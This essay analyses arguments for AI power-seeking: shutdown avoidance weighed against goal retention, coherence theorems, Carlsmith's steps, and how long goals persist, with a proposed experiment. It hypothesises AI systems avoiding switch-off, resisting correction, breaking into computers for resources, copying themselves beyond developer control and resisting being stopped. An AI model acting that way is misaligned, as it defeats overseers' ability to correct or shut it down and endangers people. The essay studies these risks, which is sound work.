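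How much staying on helps an agent achieve its current goal depends on whether it will keep that goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one account, something promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Suppose an agent's goal has a 20 per cent chance of being achieved if the agent is switched off. The chance is 80 per cent if the agent stays on and keeps the goal, but 5 per cent if it stays on and adopts a conflicting one. An agent that is sure to keep its goal should then want to stay on. If it has only a one in ten chance of keeping the goal, staying on gives the goal a 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.5 per cent chance of being achieved, so being switched off would serve that goal better. The two options are equally good when the chance of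 keeping the goal is one in five.

The same agent still has a strong reason to prevent its goal from changing. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival, though he lists exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a new final goal to make its promises credible, or drop part of a goal that takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely to matter. He also observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift.

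### Would a capable agent have to be coherent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that agents with conflicting choices waste things they want. Suppose Alice has eight apples and one orange. She swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, which is worse than not trading, however much she likes oranges. To rule out such losses, her trades must fit a consistent exchange rate between the two fruits. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to uncertain outcomes, where it leads to probabilities and expected utility. He accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. But people may be unable to spot the mistakes of a much more capable machine, in which case it will look coherent to them.

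Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that coherence in this sense doesn't make an agent goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reply in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Alice's trades, for example, are coherent if she wants to make exactly those swaps. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if we assume that Alice cares about how much fruit she ends up with, which comes close to assuming that she has a goal.

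The comment accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but adds that a system worth modelling as a utility maximiser will seem goal-directed. Description length gives the same distinction, since a utility function that just lists Alice's swaps is no shorter than the list itself. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disputes Shah's conclusion. The word "force" suggests a more modest claim than Yudkowsky's. An agent that already cares about outcomes does worse by its own standards when its choices conflict, so it has a reason to remove the conflicts. This seems right, but the force may be weak, and it doesn't act on a system that cares about nothing.

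A separate dispute is about the mathematics. The most often cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences are those of an expected utility maximiser if and only if they meet four conditions. The theorem doesn't involve losses. One of the conditions is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Critics of coherence arguments point out that an agent need not meet this condition. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Someone who was indifferent between the two would then prefer the egg with the dollar, so this person's preferences are incomplete.

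A trader could try to exploit such a person by offering the album for the egg and the dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. The person would lose a dollar without having gone against any preference. But they can prevent this, and still have incomplete preferences, by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. The critics conclude that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses.

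Defenders answer that some results do derive coherence from the absence of losses. For instance, if nobody can run a money pump on an agent, its preferences contain no cycles. That is true, but having no cycles is a much weaker property than maximising expected utility. The critics have the stronger argument here, though their rule requires the agent to remember what it turned down, so an AI agent that loses its record of earlier offers can't follow it.

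The four conditions also apply to preferences held at one moment, so an agent can meet them all with one goal at noon and a different goal at one o'clock. There is strong pressure against switching goals constantly, but only slight pressure against an occasional change. Suppose an investment manager switches between maximising profits and minimising emissions every quarter, and each switch costs 1 per cent of the fund. After 30 switches, 74 per cent of the money is left (0.99³⁰), which is bad for both goals. A manager who switches only once loses 1 per cent.

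### What each step requires

Carlsmith's argument doesn't need a perfectly coherent agent. A later essay by Carlsmith requires something narrower, "adequate execution coherence", meaning that the agent sticks to a plan well enough to complete it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the same analysis, illustrates the lack of this trait with a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. The agent must also care about consequences far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. If a coding task is due in ten minutes, breaking into other computers for extra processing power may take too long to be worthwhile.

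The steps of the argument therefore depend on different quantities:

| Step | What matters most |
|---|---|
| The system is useful enough for people to rely on it | Average level of goal-directedness |
| It chooses a plan that involves gaining power | Peak level, at the moment of choice |
| It carries the plan out | Persistence of the same goal until the plan is complete |
| It uses the power for its original goal | Persistence for longer still |
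| People can't take the power back | How reversible the damage is, and whether anything still defends it |

The last step doesn't strictly require a persistent goal. A system that disabled a country's power stations and then stopped pursuing its goal would still have done lasting harm. But Carlsmith's main reason for worrying about power-seeking, as opposed to other failures, is that a power-seeking system works against attempts to stop it. To keep resisting, the system has to keep some goal.

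Persistence also affects whether a plan is worth starting. Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company, with a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it. Suppose she values success at 10, failure at −2 and keeping her job at 3. The attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, so she tries. But suppose she knows that she would abandon the theft halfway in half of all cases, and that an abandoned theft counts as a failure. Her chance of success falls to 25 per cent and the attempt is worth only 1, less than keeping her job, so she doesn't try. She would need at least an 83 per cent chance of seeing the plan through to make the attempt worthwhile. An employee who overestimated her persistence would still try, and would often do damage without succeeding.

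How long the goal must last depends on how hard power is to get. Carlsmith notes that most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A system that could seize control in a few minutes would need to pursue its goal strongly for only those few minutes. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic accounts of the risk rely heavily on power being this easy to get. They often assume that the AI has many very easy ways to take over, so it needn't worry about failure and can avoid any method it dislikes. The post also calls the time horizon "generally a weak point in the classic arguments", because they often assume that the AI will care about the whole future of the universe, while the tasks people want done usually have much nearer deadlines.

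### Three systems with the same score

An average can hide the differences that matter here. Suppose three systems each take 100 steps left or right, starting with a goal on the right. The first takes ten steps to the right and then moves at random. The second has a 55 per cent chance of stepping right each time. The third heads straight for its current goal, but after every ten steps it tosses a coin to decide whether its next goal is on the left or right.

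| System | Average steps towards the first goal | MEG for the first goal (nats) | Score for its current goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, strong pursuit | 55 | 0.50 | 6.9, all from the first ten steps |
| Weak, steady pursuit | 55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strong pursuit of changing goals | 55 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

The MEG scores are averages over many episodes, with each step towards the first goal worth +1 and each step away −1. They are identical because the measure fits one rate to the whole episode. The last column shows the results when the rate and the goal are allowed to change.

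The first system is dangerous if ten good steps are enough to, for example, copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control. The second would get all ten right only about once in 400 attempts. But over 10,000 steps, the second makes an average net gain of 1,000 steps, while the first still has its original ten. Weak pursuit of a goal can therefore add up to a lot if mistakes cause only small setbacks and nobody intervenes.

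The third system is the hardest to judge. It rarely gets far towards any goal that someone names in advance, which seems reassuring, but if resources help with nearly every goal, it may collect them whichever goal it has and still have them when the goal changes. Similarly, a country whose governments alternate between rival parties still collects taxes every year. But a government that expects to lose the next election has less reason to save, and its successor may spend whatever it leaves. Instrumental convergence could therefore partly make up for the system's lack of persistence, but it doesn't guarantee that power accumulates.

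### How long a goal lasts

Small differences in persistence grow quickly over many steps. If an agent keeps its goal with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, it still has the goal after n steps with probability pⁿ:

| Chance of keeping the goal at each step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 |
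| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

An agent that seems almost perfectly steady in a short test may still be unable to complete a long plan. Cutting the risk of losing the goal in any given period by a factor of ten makes the goal last about ten times as long.

Real steps are unlikely to be independent. An agent with a written plan can return to its goal after losing it. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of losing the goal at each step and, once it has lost it, a 10 per cent chance at each step of rereading its instructions and recovering. In the long run it is pursuing the goal 91 per cent of the time (0.1/0.11). The chance that it never strays in 100 steps is still 37 per cent, but many plans can succeed despite a few interruptions.

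Some runs may also be steadier than others. If half of all runs keep the goal with probability 0.999 per step and half with probability 0.98, then 52 per cent still have it after 100 steps. If every run had the average probability of 0.9895, 35 per cent would. Most of the runs that still have the goal come from the steadier half, so a run that has already kept its goal for a long time is more likely than a new one to keep it at the next step.

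Retries help with ordinary mistakes. If an agent fails 1 per cent of its steps but notices every failure and can retry once, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 99 per cent. Retries help much less when an agent loses its goal, because it then has no reason to try again. Memory can also make the problem worse. In the goal-drift experiments, some models continued the drift in a record inherited from another model.

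A similar calculation applies to success at tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human could explain how AI agents performed on a set of software and research tasks. Each agent would then have a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of the tasks that take a person an hour, a quarter of those that take two hours, and 90 per cent of those that take about nine minutes.

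Ord's half-life measures success, and an agent can fail without losing its goal. But if success requires pursuing the goal to the end, an agent that completes half of its eight-hour tasks must have kept or recovered its goal in at least half of them. If lost goals caused every failure, and the risk of failure stayed constant, the agent would have about a one in a million chance of keeping a goal through 20 eight-hour working days. If lost goals accounted for only a tenth of the risk, the chance would be 25 per cent. We therefore can't tell from task lengths alone whether an agent could carry out a month-long plan. Evidence about why agents fail matters more, and there is little of it, although Hägele and colleagues did find that errors became more erratic as models reasoned and acted for longer.

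### Long tasks without lasting goals

Some people think coherence is the wrong thing to examine. Human beings have muddled and conflicting goals, yet they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never come about by chance. A ball rolling downhill fits a very simple utility function but threatens nobody. On this view, the important questions are how much influence a system has on the world and whether people can direct it. This is a good reason not to infer safety from a low coherence score. But it doesn't remove the need for persistence, because roads and helicopters take years of work towards the same end. People manage this partly through contracts, drawings and colleagues, which keep a project going when one person's attention wanders.

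Carlsmith's stronger reply is that developers are trying to build the persistence the argument needs. A useful assistant has to finish a week-long coding project or run a company, so developers want it to carry out its plans. Tasks such as managing a retirement portfolio also require concern for the fairly distant future. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about an unlimited future, but thinks one could arise by accident, for example if a system interpreted "harmlessness" as minimising harm at any time. He also expects that people could get a lot of useful work from systems that lack the dangerous combination.

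In a forum debate, one commenter predicted that AIs wouldn't need goals that carry over from one situation to another to succeed at long tasks. They could, for example, write a book with foreshadowing without having any general goals of their own. The commenter gave a 70 per cent chance that, by December 2025, AI-written novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter thought there was an 85 per cent chance that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Someone objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and the disagreement was almost entirely about that.

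By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This supports the part of the prediction about long tasks, though it doesn't settle the bet about novels. The part about goals is harder to check. Menon and colleagues' test with edited prompts and the studies of models' preferences give mixed evidence, and none of it shows that completing today's long tasks depends on goals that hold across situations.

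Even if the model has no lasting goal, the system it is part of might. A simple program can store a goal in a file and show it to a fresh copy of the model every hour for a year. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, since a planning agent can consist of many parts that don't plan by themselves. A researcher should measure the persistence of such a system's goals across the model, the file and the program together.

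An experiment could test the model separately by giving it a series of unrelated long jobs, each in a fresh run with no shared notes and with an opportunity to obtain extra computing time that the job doesn't need. A model that pursues computing time only as a means to the current job should usually not take the extra time. A model that takes it in job after job without prompting would show the kind of goal that the commenter predicted long tasks wouldn't require.
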